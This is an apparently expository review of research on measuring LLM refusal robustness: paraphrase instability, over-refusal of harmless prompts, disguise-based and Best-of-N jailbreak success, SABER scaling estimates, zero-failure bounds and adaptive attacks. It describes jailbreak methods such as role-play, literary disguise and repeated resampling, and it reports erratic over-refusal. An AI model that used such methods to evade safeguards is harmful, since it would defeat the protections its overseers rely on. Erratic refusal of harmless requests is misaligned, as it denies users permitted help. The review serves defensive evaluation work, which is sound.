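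Filters have the same weakness. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased chatbot replies and ran them through six open filters that score safety from 0 to 1. In one example, a filter gave one polite refusal 0.98 and another 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe. Fewer than 1% of the replies first rated confidently safe changed label under any paraphrase, compared with 36% to 75% of those first rated confidently unsafe. The second group was probably small, because its percentages include round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

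Training the filters to score paraphrases alike reduced their average flip rates by 45% to 81%. Training toward the mean score of each set made the filters less accurate because it pushed scores toward "safe", which can lower the flip rate because a filter that labels everything safe never flips. Pinneri and Louizos used a more cautious target that raised accuracy for five of the six filters. The improvement did not fully carry over to unfamiliar styles, such as mock legal prose. There, the larger Granite Guardian filter's flip rate on confidently safe replies rose from 19% to 27%.

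### Confusion Index, Rate and Depth

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) proposes three more detailed measures of inconsistent refusals. All its prompts are harmless, so the measures describe erratic over-refusal and can't show how easily a harmful request gets through.

The researchers took 2,000 harmless but risky-looking prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and had each one rewritten in five ways. A rewrite had to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.60 with the original, to keep the request similar, and a character overlap of at most 0.90, to exclude near copies. It also had to get a middling score from automated detectors of harmful text. The resulting collection, ParaGuard, has more than 10,000 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt at temperature 0 and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry"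 or "cannot".

For each refused prompt *r*, they found the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings and compared *r* with each of them in three ways. Token drift is the average distance between the embeddings of corresponding tokens. Probability shift is the average difference in how likely the model considered those tokens. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how unexpected the model found each prompt as a whole, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For an accepted prompt *a*, the confusion score is

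*CS*(*a*, *r*) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

With invented values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.32 + 0.03 + 0.45 = 0.80. The three measures follow from these scores:

*CI*(*r*) = mean of *CS*(*a*, *r*) over the five accepted neighbors

Confusion Index = mean of *CI*(*r*) over all refused prompts

Confusion Rate = share of refused prompts with *CI*(*r*) ≥ 0.75

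Confusion Depth = standard deviation of *CI*(*r*) over all refused prompts

Despite its name, Confusion Depth measures how much the scores vary from one refusal to another. The table has results for six of the nine models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
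| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of harmless prompts, but their Confusion Rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it does so are separate properties. This is plausible, but the Confusion Rate exaggerates the contrast. The average index for the nine models ranges only from 0.670 to 0.754. Because the threshold of 0.75 is near the top of that range, a small difference in the average produces a large difference in the rate.

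The score is also hard to interpret. The five neighbors can come from anywhere in the collection, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. Because every component measures a difference, two nearly identical prompts with opposite decisions would score close to zero, even though they would be the clearest contradiction. A flip rate within each original set would avoid both problems.

Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B's refusals were more consistent when the wording looked risky, but their results fit overlap in wording better than risk. The model's Confusion Rate was 59% for one group of low-risk paraphrases, compared with 27% for another low-risk group and 28% for a high-risk group, both of which shared few characters with the original requests. The evidence is thin, since the 27% and 28% are about 3 of 11 refusals and 5 of 18.

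### Refusal Boundary Entropy

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) began with 66 harmful requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, such as requests for ransom notes, malware and programs that record keystrokes. Each request had 25 variations of five types, including giving the model a role and making the request hypothetical. Heverin coded every reply by hand as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

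Refusal Boundary Entropy measures how mixed the outcomes are:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of replies in each of the three classes, and an empty class adds nothing. If a model refuses all 25 variations, the entropy is 0. If it refuses 20, partly complies with 3 and fully complies with 2, the shares are 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, and the entropy is 0.26 + 0.37 + 0.29, or about 0.92 bits. The maximum, with equal shares, is about 1.58 bits.

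GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. Even so, GPT-4o gave partial or full help on at least one variation of 27.7% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%. The median entropy per request was zero for both models, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of requests.

The content requested mattered much more than the family of variation, which had a statistically detectable but small effect. GPT-4o gave at least partial help on 16% of the variations asking for ransomware text, and GPT-4.1 on 24%, but neither helped with any that asked for malware code. The ransomware category may be very small, because those percentages equal 4 and 6 out of 25, and a single original request would produce 25 variations.

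Entropy can't show whether the unstable answers are dangerous, because the calculation treats all outcomes alike. If the numbers in the example were swapped, so that the model fully complied 20 times and refused twice, the entropy would still be 0.92 bits. Fully complying with all 25 variations gives an entropy of zero, just as refusing them all does. Even when the model refuses most variations, 5 vague partial answers would add as much entropy as 5 complete sets of instructions. A report of entropy therefore also needs the shares of refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and some assessment of what the harmful replies contained.

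Pooling all the requests before calculating the entropy also mixes differences between requests with the effect of rewording. A model that always refused half of its requests and always answered the rest would have a pooled entropy of 1 bit, even though no rewording ever changed its decision. The values for individual requests are therefore better evidence of sensitivity to wording than the pooled values Heverin reports, which are 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1.

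Some variations changed the request itself as well as its wording. One family altered the amount of detail, and others asked for a high-level or conceptual answer. A model that refuses to give instructions but gives a general explanation may be responding sensibly to different requests, so some of what Heverin counts as instability could be good judgement.

### What disguise does to the same goals

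In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful requests from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, by having a language model rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles. They then added an analytical task that would draw out the same harmful information. Each attempt was a single message and was not tailored to the target model. The benchmark has 7,047 items, and they ran it on 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

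The original requests had an attack success rate of 3.84%. When rewritten in a different style, they succeeded about 55% of the time, ranging from 37% for the least effective style to 65% for the most effective. Success rates on the rewritten requests ranged from 9.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Of the three broad kinds of harm, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had the highest rate, at 57%, though none of these requests succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6.

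Results on the original requests barely predicted which models would fail when the requests were reworded. Rewording raised the success rate against Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by 72.5 points to 74.1%, which implies a rate of under 2% on the original requests. It raised the combined rate for Anthropic's models by 14 points to 16.7%, which implies about 3% on the originals. On the original requests alone, Kimi would have looked at least as safe as Claude.

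The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Three language models, all of them also among the models tested, judged the replies by majority vote, and people reviewed the unclear cases. The judges were told to label a reply unsafe when in doubt. Because every rewrite came with an extra task, the results can't separate the effect of style from the effect of the task. Galisai and colleagues also disguised only harmful requests, so some of the lower success rates may come from models refusing the format itself, as with encoded text.

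### Why wording matters

Refusal training uses a limited set of examples, and a model may learn to refuse based on their wording as well as their harm. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part from requests used in refusal training. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 4% of these harmless requests before the training and 100% after training on refusals alone.

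When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, the model still refused 71% of the requests left out of training, but only 45% after GPT-4o reworded them to be much less like the originals. The model seems to have refused partly because the requests resembled its training examples. However, the versions least like the originals also left out details, so wording was not the only change. A harmful request unlike any of the training examples could get through for the same reason, though this experiment did not test that.

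Better-chosen examples can reduce wrongful refusals. When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 based on the leftovers, the model's wrongful refusals of math problems fell from 96% to 1%, but the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) explores another way to reduce wrongful refusals, by training models on the reasons for refusing rather than on stock phrases.

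A second explanation is that rewording a request may change how the reply begins, which then affects the rest of it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that their predictions differed most over the first few tokens. In one test, Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of requests. When the researchers made its replies begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. This suggests that a rewording that makes a refusal slightly less likely at the first token could change the whole reply, but Qi and colleagues did not test paraphrases.

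Later work supports this account but suggests the problem is fixable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration to a training signal that weakens later in the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), reordering the training examples for three models roughly tripled the total suppression of harmful tokens compared with a standard method, with large gains well past the opening. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

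Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign in four open models that reasoning at length before answering makes a model depend less on wording, even though it gives the model time to work out what the user wants. They could predict whether a model would eventually refuse, with 76% to 88% accuracy, from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The first word it wrote was a much weaker predictor. The internal state became strongly predictive only near the end of the prompt. Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. So the decision seems to form largely as the model processes the request, before it writes anything.

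*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that refusal in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, responded to a narrow internal signal of harm and made little use of the broader information the model used to judge right and wrong. Such a model might help with an act it can identify as wrong if the wording doesn't trigger the harm signal. The paper's causal experiment covered only 42 pairs of requests, all on OLMo-3. In a less thorough comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals drew on broader moral content, so the same explanation may not hold for every model.

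## What happens when the same request is tried many times?

Rewording a refused request takes some thought, but sending it again takes none, and the second reply may be different. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. In every other case at least one succeeds:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

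For a request that succeeds 2% of the time, the chance passes one half at the 35th attempt.

### Two guardrails with the same refusal rate

Suppose two guardrails, A and B, each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests when a tester sends every request once, so both have a refusal rate of 98%. Guardrail A always answers the same two requests and never answers the rest. Guardrail B answers each request 2% of the time.

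Repeating a request doesn't help an attacker against A. Its ASR@N, the share of harmful goals for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, stays at 2% however large N is. For B, it rises to about 18% at 10 attempts and 87% at 100. Someone who wants help with one particular request will probably never get it from A, but will eventually get it from B if they keep trying. Running the same test a second time would usually distinguish A from B, because A would answer the same two requests again and B would probably answer different ones.

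Repetition can also reverse a ranking. On a single attempt, a guardrail that always answers the same 5 requests in 100 looks worse than B, which answers 2%. After three attempts, B has answered almost 6% of the requests at least once, while the other guardrail is still at 5%.

Testers need a success rate for each request, not just an average over all requests, to know which kind of guardrail they have. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent each prompt to a model 100 times at each of three temperatures. The average failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater takes the failures at temperature 0 as evidence of randomness, but a model that always failed on the same 5.5% of prompts would produce the same average. In a second experiment, four models that looked alike after three or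 fewer samples per prompt had noticeably different failure rates after 20 to 100 samples.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies in practice. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reply can change in wording without changing from a refusal to an answer, so this result does not show that repeated attempts get past refusals at temperature 0, but it is a reason to test whether they do.

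A few repeats are enough to find out what a model usually does. In *The Instability of Safety*, one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three replies matched it for 95%. But the majority verdict is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. A request that a model refuses 19 times in 20 counts as refused, yet someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

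### Requests that differ in difficulty

Real guardrails fall between A and B, with some requests that nearly always fail, some that often succeed and many in between. ASR@N is then the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* over all the requests. Measuring it directly for a large N requires generating and judging many replies. For example, 1,000 attempts at each of 400 requests produce 400,000 replies.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to estimate it from a smaller test, which they call SABER. They assume that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape:

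density at *p* ∝ *p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1)

The average of *p* is α/(α + β). If α is less than 1, *p* is close to zero for many requests, so success is possible but rare.

Suppose guardrail C has α = 0.4 and β = 19.6, which also gives an average of 2%. A test with one attempt per request could not distinguish it from A or B.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
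| Guardrail A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Guardrail B | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Guardrail C | 2% | 15% | 52% | 80% |

C keeps pace with B at first and then falls behind, because its easy requests give way early and the remaining ones are harder.

To apply SABER, a tester sends each request *n* times, perhaps 100, and counts the successes. A standard optimizer then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. This takes account of the noise in each count, since a request that succeeded once in 100 attempts might really have a *p* of 0.3% or 3%. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*N* over the fitted distribution gives a scaling law for large N:

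ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − *c* × *N*^(−α)

The constant *c* depends on both α and β, but only α determines how quickly the share of resistant requests shrinks. In the range Feng and colleagues consider typical, the approximation is off by less than about one percentage point once N reaches 20.

Their preferred version avoids calculating *c*. The same law applies at *n* attempts, where the tester has already measured the result, so dividing one equation by the other removes the constant:

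ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimate. If ASR@100 is 50% and α is 0.4, the predicted ASR for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1^0.4, or about 80%. With an α of 0.2, it would be 68%. A larger α therefore means ASR grows faster with more attempts, although one passage in the paper states the opposite.

The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In the same example, reaching 95% would take about 32,000 attempts per request. Feng and colleagues tested this in three cases where the true number was known. From 200 attempts per request, they estimated that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, compared with measured figures of 484, 320 and 223.

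### How accurate are the predictions?

Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, using two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request and compared it with the measured value. SABER's 12 predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25.

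The baseline, which was off by 12.04 points, treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it predicts that a request with 0 successes in 100 tries will never succeed. But a request with a true *p* of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. SABER does better because it infers from the other requests that some of those with no successes have a small but nonzero *p*.

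The average error makes SABER look somewhat more accurate than it is, because in 5 of the 12 combinations the measured ASR@1000 was above 98%, which left little room for a large error. The largest error was 6 points, when SABER predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate. The method does work with little data, though. Cutting the test from 159 requests to 80 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

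The measurements also include a case where the more successful of two attacks depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text succeeded less often on one attempt than an attack from a model trained to write adversarial text. The random changes overtook it at 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. Ranking the attacks by a single attempt would have led a developer to focus on the wrong one. Because repetition alone can raise success rates so much, resampling is also a useful baseline for comparing attacks.

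### Is there a power law?

SABER's formula is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by the same factor, about 2.5 when α is 0.4. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported a similar pattern for Best-of-N jailbreaking, which resends a request with random variations. They fitted a slightly different formula, −log(ASR@*N*) ≈ *aN*^(−*b*), which becomes equivalent to SABER's as ASR@*N* approaches 100%.

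The power law is puzzling at first, because the chance that all *N* attempts at a single request fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. The easy requests succeed first, so the remaining ones are harder on average, and the average chance of failure falls more slowly than exponentially even though each request's own chance falls exponentially. The paper proves that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). A Beta distribution has this property, with *b* equal to α.

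The explanation also accounts for an exception in the 2024 data, Llama 3 8B, where repeated attempts succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the success rate.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent is not fixed. In a test of 400 harmful requests with up to 10,000 attempts each, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of *p* is roughly bell-shaped. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than any power law would require, so the share of requests refused on every attempt falls faster as attempts accumulate. The underlying model is based on the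 physics of glass and treats each refusal as a barrier that a random jump may clear.

To compare the approaches, Biroli fitted each to at most 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests that would still have failed after up to 10,000 attempts. For two Qwen models, the new formula was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. SABER's Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller model and almost 2 for the larger. A plain power law was even less accurate with some judges.

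These factors sometimes make little practical difference. For the smaller model, the two formulas were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by then fewer than one request in 1,000 was expected to have been refused every time. Whether 99.9% or 99.99% of requests eventually succeed makes no difference to anyone judging that guardrail. The choice of formula matters more for a system that still refuses many requests after hundreds of attempts. Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of it uses noise that the tester adds to a model's internal representation of the text, which customers of a commercial service cannot do. A smaller test with random changes to the characters gave curves of the same form.

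Other researchers have reported that the power law eventually changes into an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test. Once repeated attempts have succeeded on every request except the hardest, the curve describes only that request, and the chance that a single request has resisted every attempt falls exponentially. The change came later in larger subsets of requests. A sudden acceleration at the end of a published curve may therefore reflect the number of requests tested rather than a weakness in the guardrail.

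### Extrapolating without false precision

If the exponent rises with N, as Biroli found, a fixed exponent fitted to a few attempts will predict too few successes over many attempts. SABER's tendency to underestimate is consistent with this. For other guardrails, the prediction could be too high. A Beta distribution assumes every request has some chance of success, so its ASR@N always climbs toward 100%, which would be badly wrong for guardrail A. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension with a fixed share of unbreakable requests, such as those a filter always blocks, so the curve levels off below 100%. But a test of 100 attempts cannot distinguish a request that can never succeed from one that succeeds once in a million attempts.

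An error range helps, but it covers only part of the uncertainty. In the earlier example, if α might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the prediction for 1,000 attempts runs from 75% to 84%, but that range still assumes the Beta distribution is right. Feng and colleagues checked predictions for ten times as many attempts as they had measured, and neither their results nor Biroli's would justify extending a curve from 100 attempts to a million. A report should show where the measured part of a curve ends and the extrapolated part begins, because the measured part is more trustworthy.

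The more times a request is tried, the more likely the judge is to wrongly label at least one reply as harmful. If a judge mislabels one safe reply in 1,000, a guardrail that never allows a harmful reply will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. Biroli's main judge, one of the Granite Guardian filters, made mistakes far more often. It labelled 4.4% of replies unsafe, but when people checked a sample of those, only 14% were actually harmful. False alarms at that rate, if spread evenly over the requests, would make nearly all of them look broken within 100 attempts. A second judge labelled only 0.3% of replies unsafe, and people agreed with 79% of its labels. Biroli repeated the main comparisons with the second judge and got similar results, so the argument about the curve's shape is better supported than the absolute success rates.

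### One success or reliable success

ASR@N is a suitable measure when an attacker needs a harmful answer only once, such as a single set of instructions. Other attackers need the same jailbreak to work every time, such as a criminal who sells it to customers or builds it into software that sends thousands of requests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*^*k*. A jailbreak that works half the time therefore has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, but a 0.1% chance of working all ten times.

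Counting the requests on which a guardrail fails at least once can rank guardrails in the opposite order from counting those on which it fails every time. Over ten attempts, guardrail A fails every time on 2% of requests and guardrail B on almost none, yet B is far more likely to fail at least once, which is all some attackers need. Both rankings are valid, so a tester has to decide which attacker to worry about before choosing between them.

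Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak only if it gets a harmful verdict ten times out of ten. They tested four automated attacks on five open models and found that this rule reduced the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

The drop came entirely from inconsistent judging, not from unreliable jailbreaks. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it gave the same verdict on the same reply, the success rate after ten verdicts was identical to the rate after one. For one attack, the rate after ten verdicts was 86% at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. The experiment is a good reason to fix and report the judge's temperature, but it gives a developer little information about how often an attacker could reuse a jailbreak.

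Measuring that would mean sending the same jailbreak repeatedly and having a stable judge assess each new reply. Even a good judge would distort the result. If it recognized 95% of harmful replies, a jailbreak that worked every time would get ten harmful verdicts in a row only about 60% of the time. Requiring every attempt to succeed therefore makes attacks look weaker when the judge misses harmful replies, while counting any single success makes them look stronger when the judge flags harmless ones.

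### What zero failures prove

A guardrail that refuses every request in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

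95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

HarmBench has 400 text requests, and zero failures in that many trials gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives bounds of 0.57% for 520 trials and 0.14% for 2,100. If a failure rate of 0.57% applied evenly to every request, as in guardrail B, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

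Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appear in a trial. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Thorough checking matters for guardrails too, because a judge that misses harmful replies can produce a perfect score.

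The trials also need to be roughly independent. Sending 400 different requests once each puts a bound on the average failure rate for requests of that kind, while sending one request 400 times only bounds the failure rate for that request. Sending four requests 100 times each also produces 400 replies, but you learn very little from them about a fifth request, and treating them as 400 independent trials would make the bound on the average rate far too low.

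The usual formula for error bars gives a margin of error of zero when a test has no failures, because it is based on the observed variation and there is none. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests because the standard ones contain the true value less often than they should. Guardrails A and B each failed twice in 100 attempts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7%. If the failure rate were the same for every request, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be somewhere between 5% and 52%.

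Kaur calculates how much a test with no failures should raise confidence in a developer's claim to have halved a failure rate. If the claimed drop is from 1% to 0.5%, 520 trials without a failure multiply the odds in favor of the claim by about 14. If it is from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. For rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not double them. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size can support claims about common failures but not about rare, catastrophic ones, for which developers need other kinds of evidence. A test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones may help more than a longer test. If a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful attempt to break a system provides about as much evidence as 4,400 passive prompts without a failure would for a failure rate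 near 0.1%.

Testers also can't rank two systems if neither fails during testing. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models that typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs, so the researchers could not determine from those runs whether further training had made failures rarer. They propose altering the model so that it fails more often, measuring the altered model's failure rate, and using that to calculate the original rate. The calculation depends on failures increasing predictably as the model is altered, which a tester would have to check.

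### How many attempts does a real attacker get?

The tests above let an attacker fail hundreds or thousands of times without consequences. A company that runs its own model can close accounts, limit each account's requests, and watch for people who keep repeating a harmful request. These measures don't change *p*, so they don't affect the refusal rate, but they can greatly reduce N.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that guardrail B's owner closes an account after any failed attempt with probability *q*. The chance that one account succeeds before it closes is

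*p* ÷ (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

With *p* at 2% and *q* at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is 17%, compared with 87% for 100 attempts without bans. If *q* is 50%, it falls to 4%. But bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. With 20 accounts and a *q* of 10%, the attacker has a 98% chance. A rate limit on its own only slows the attacker. At 100 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take ten days. The delay is useful mainly because it gives the company more time to notice. Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces none of these limits.

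*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many replies to a given prompt a model can generate before one is likely to be unsafe. A company could use these predictions to limit repeats, allowing fewer for riskier prompts. The paper notes that replies are not always independent of one another, and that if one reply in a million is unsafe, a test of ten replies will almost never include an unsafe one.

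Limits on individuals don't help much when many people each ask once. If 100,000 people each send a request that succeeds one time in 10,000, about ten of them will get an answer without having to ask again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict this risk from small tests. They estimated how likely each of several hundred queries was to produce dangerous chemical or biological information, then used the ten highest values to forecast the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to make forecasts about 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

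Across all the settings Jones and colleagues tested, only 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, which is a wide margin. About a third were underestimates. They also assumed that the test queries came from the same source as the later ones and that nobody adjusted a query after a refusal. Even so, a forecast like this is more useful to a developer than a clean test result, because it gives some idea of what will happen when the number of requests grows a hundredfold.

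## What do adaptive attackers find that a fixed test misses?

Repeating a request is the simplest way to try to get past a refusal. An attacker who instead revises the request based on the refusal may get an answer, even if the system would have refused the original request a thousand times.

Testers can check a guardrail at three levels. The easiest test is a list of plain harmful requests, such as the one HELM takes from HarmBench. A static attack set is usually harder because it adds disguises that have already worked on some system, but the tester still chooses every input in advance. In an adaptive attack, a person or program uses each reply to choose the next attempt, so two systems may receive entirely different inputs.

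### How an automated attacker works

An automated attacker proposes inputs, observes the replies, scores how close each reply came to the goal, and revises the most promising inputs. It repeats this until an input works or the budget runs out. A second language model often writes the inputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop in otherwise very different attacks, including those carried out by people through trial and error.

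Adaptive attackers rely on feedback from each attempt to improve the next. If a filter returns a confidence score with its verdict, an attacker can see that one blocked attempt scored 0.97 and another 0.81, and build on the second. If the filter returns only a refusal, the attacker can't tell which attempt came closer to passing. Some attackers can also see the probabilities a model assigns to each token, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can inspect all its weights and internal computations.

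An adaptive attacker bases each attempt on earlier ones, so the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which assumes independent attempts, no longer applies. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time at first, and the attacker learns enough from every ten failures to add one percentage point. The chance of success within 50 attempts is then 78%, compared with 39% if the rate had stayed at 1%. But an attacker who keeps refining a hopeless idea may do worse than one who tries 50 unrelated ideas.

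A developer can train a guardrail on a fixed set of attacks, or on similar ones, until it blocks the whole set. The guardrail may have learned to recognize the harmful goal or only what those particular attacks look like, and the score is the same either way. Doing this against an adaptive attacker is much harder, because after each fix the attacker searches again, starting from whatever still gets through.

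### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons built a jailbreak benchmark on top of its AILuminate safety test to compare the first two levels. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* explains its main measure:

Resilience Gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

The benchmark first measures a system's safety on ordinary test prompts, then applies a standard set of jailbreaks, including role-playing, misdirection and encoding. The same automated evaluator judges both sets of replies, since a stricter one in the second round could produce a gap between the two results even if the system behaved the same way.

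In version 0.5, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack. Five systems that also accept images lost 25.27 points on average. MLCommons reports that all 39 text models scored lower under attack, and 35 fell far enough to receive a lower grade. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned the top grade of "Excellent", and three earned "Very Good". The results don't name the systems, so a customer can't use them to choose one. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5, a draft.

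The gap between a system's fixed-test score and its score under adaptive attack is easy to misread without the scores themselves. A system that falls from 99% to 85% has a gap of 14 points, but it is much safer than one that falls from 60% to 55%, a gap of 5 points.

MLCommons describes the attacks in the benchmark as "widely shared and known", and Artificial Analysis's index also uses common adversarial techniques. A good result on either may only mean that the developer prepared for those attacks. A bad result is still strong evidence of weakness, since every developer could have prepared, and most of the systems lost a grade anyway.

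### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 newly written ones to test how they handle unfamiliar attacks. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

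Part of these drops comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were, so a filter that lets nearly everything through scores much higher on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because the same arithmetic implies that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only about a third of the new ones.

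Young raises the possibility that Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on the public prompts, or on similar ones, but acknowledges that he can't prove it. The new prompts may also have been harder, as well as less familiar, because most of them presented the request as part of ordinary business or research. Some may not have deserved a block. One of the paper's examples asks how to protect against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. To test the effect of familiarity more fairly, researchers could rewrite the public prompts in the same style as the new ones and compare the results.

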